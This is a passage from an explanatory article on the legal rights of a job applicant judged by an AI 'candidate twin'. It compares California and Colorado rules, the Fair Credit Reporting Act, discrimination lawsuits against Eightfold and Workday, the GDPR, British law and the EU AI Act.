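If the recruiter simply rejects everyone with a bad answer from the twin, California's rules do apply. The employer must tell applicants about the technology before or when it collects their data. It must explain how the technology works, what part people play in the decision and how applicants can opt out. Applicants can also ask how the system used their data and what output it produced.

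Employers must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They don't have to offer either if they use the technology only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

This exception probably wouldn't cover Nadia's twin, because it predicted how long she would stay, not how well she would work. An employer whose twin predicted performance would have a better argument, but would also have to show that the twin works, which no vendor of candidate twins appears to have done. If regulators enforced that condition, the exception would favour structured tests with a track record and exclude most twins.

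Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules don't mention a right to correction for automated decisions, although California's privacy law gives people a general right to correct inaccurate personal information.

### Credit-reporting law and Eightfold

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, could give some applicants more protection than either state's rules. It regulates companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. A report can cover someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life rather than their finances.

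Before buying such a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get their written permission. It must also send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute errors, and the company that wrote the report must normally investigate within 30 days. The company must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.

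In January 2026, two job applicants in California sued the hiring-software company Eightfold under this act and a similar state law. They allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants from outside sources and scored their likely success from 0 to 5 without following these rules. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or employers provide. The case concerns the scoring system, not Eightfold's newer product that lets applicants make twins of themselves.

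If courts accept that such scores are consumer reports, a vendor that sold a twin of Nadia would probably have to follow the same rules. The Federal Trade Commission has already applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to profiles based partly on social networks. In 2012, the data company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the commission's charges that it had marketed such profiles to recruiters without complying with the act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that algorithmic scores used in hiring can be consumer reports, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. The act has not changed, so courts will have to decide whether it covers these scores.

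The act protects Nadia much less if the employer built the twin itself, because no outside company then supplies a report. This gives an employer an incentive to avoid these duties by having its own staff paste her posts into a chatbot, even though a specialist vendor might have tested its twins more carefully.

### Discrimination law and Workday

Discrimination law applies regardless of who built the twin. Suppose Nadia is 31 and recently married, and the twin predicts that she will leave the job because women like her often have children. An employer that rejects her because of this prediction may be discriminating on grounds of sex, even if the recruiter sees only "likely to leave within a year".

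American law also restricts some hiring methods that unintentionally harm one group more than another, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. Under federal law on race and sex discrimination, an employer using such a method must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. This would be difficult for an employer with no evidence that its twins predict how long people stay.

The most important current case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024, a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed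 on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates.

The case matters for twins because it shows that applicants may be able to sue a vendor directly. Colorado's law also divides responsibility between vendors and employers by fault. It voids contract terms that would protect either from paying for its own discrimination, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains.

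The law on disparate-impact claims by job applicants is less certain for age than for race and sex. Two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age discrimination act lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. The judge in the Workday case has nevertheless let the applicants' claim proceed. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so applicants depend more on private lawsuits and state law.

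Someone like Nadia will find discrimination hard to prove. She needs figures on what the twins predicted for many applicants, or access to her own twin. An expert with access could replace her name and other signs of her sex, ask the same question repeatedly, and see whether the predicted departure date changes.

### What Nadia gets in each place

The table compares her main rights. It assumes that Colorado's and California's rules are already in effect, and it shows the AI Act's hiring rules as they will apply from December 2027.

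| Law and situation | Notice | Explanation | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, recruiter really decides | Told about the data collected and its source | Copy of her data, probably with the twin's answer | Wrong post; unclear for the prediction | No right |
| GDPR, recruiter follows the twin | Also told that the decision is automated | Which data the employer used and how | Same | Yes, if an exception allows the decision at all |
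| Britain, recruiter follows the twin | Yes | Information about the decision | Similar to the GDPR | Yes |
| AI Act | Told that the employer uses the system | The twin's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right | Trained oversight, but no right to an appeal |
| Colorado | General notice, then details within 30 days of rejection | The twin's role and, on request, the kinds and sources of data | Wrong post, but not the prediction | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
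| California, recruiter really decides | None under the new rules | None under the new rules | General privacy right only | None |
| California, recruiter follows the twin | Before or when the employer collects data | How the system used her data and what it predicted | General privacy right only | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
| Credit-reporting act, if a vendor's twin is a consumer report | Yes, and her written permission is required | Copy of the report before rejection | Can dispute errors with the vendor | No right |

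Nadia has fewer rights under the GDPR and in California if the recruiter thinks independently, because lawmakers assumed that people need less protection when a human makes the decision. But a twin can mislead even a conscientious recruiter. A recruiter who has read that Nadia "would probably leave within a year" may view an ordinary gap in her CV less favourably, even while trying to give the prediction little weight. Colorado's threshold deals with this better because it depends on whether the prediction affected the outcome.

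Another problem in the two American states is that Nadia's posts were public. Both states' privacy laws define personal data to exclude information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, and Colorado's new law uses the same definition as the state's privacy law. An employer could argue that a twin built only from public posts doesn't process personal data. This argument is weaker if the employer combines the posts with Nadia's application, as it would have to do to decide whether to hire her. The prediction itself may also be personal data. California's attorney general took that view of inferences in 2022, even when a company draws them from public information, and Colorado's draft rules treat predictions and profiles as personal data that applicants can ask to see. European law has no general exclusion for public posts.
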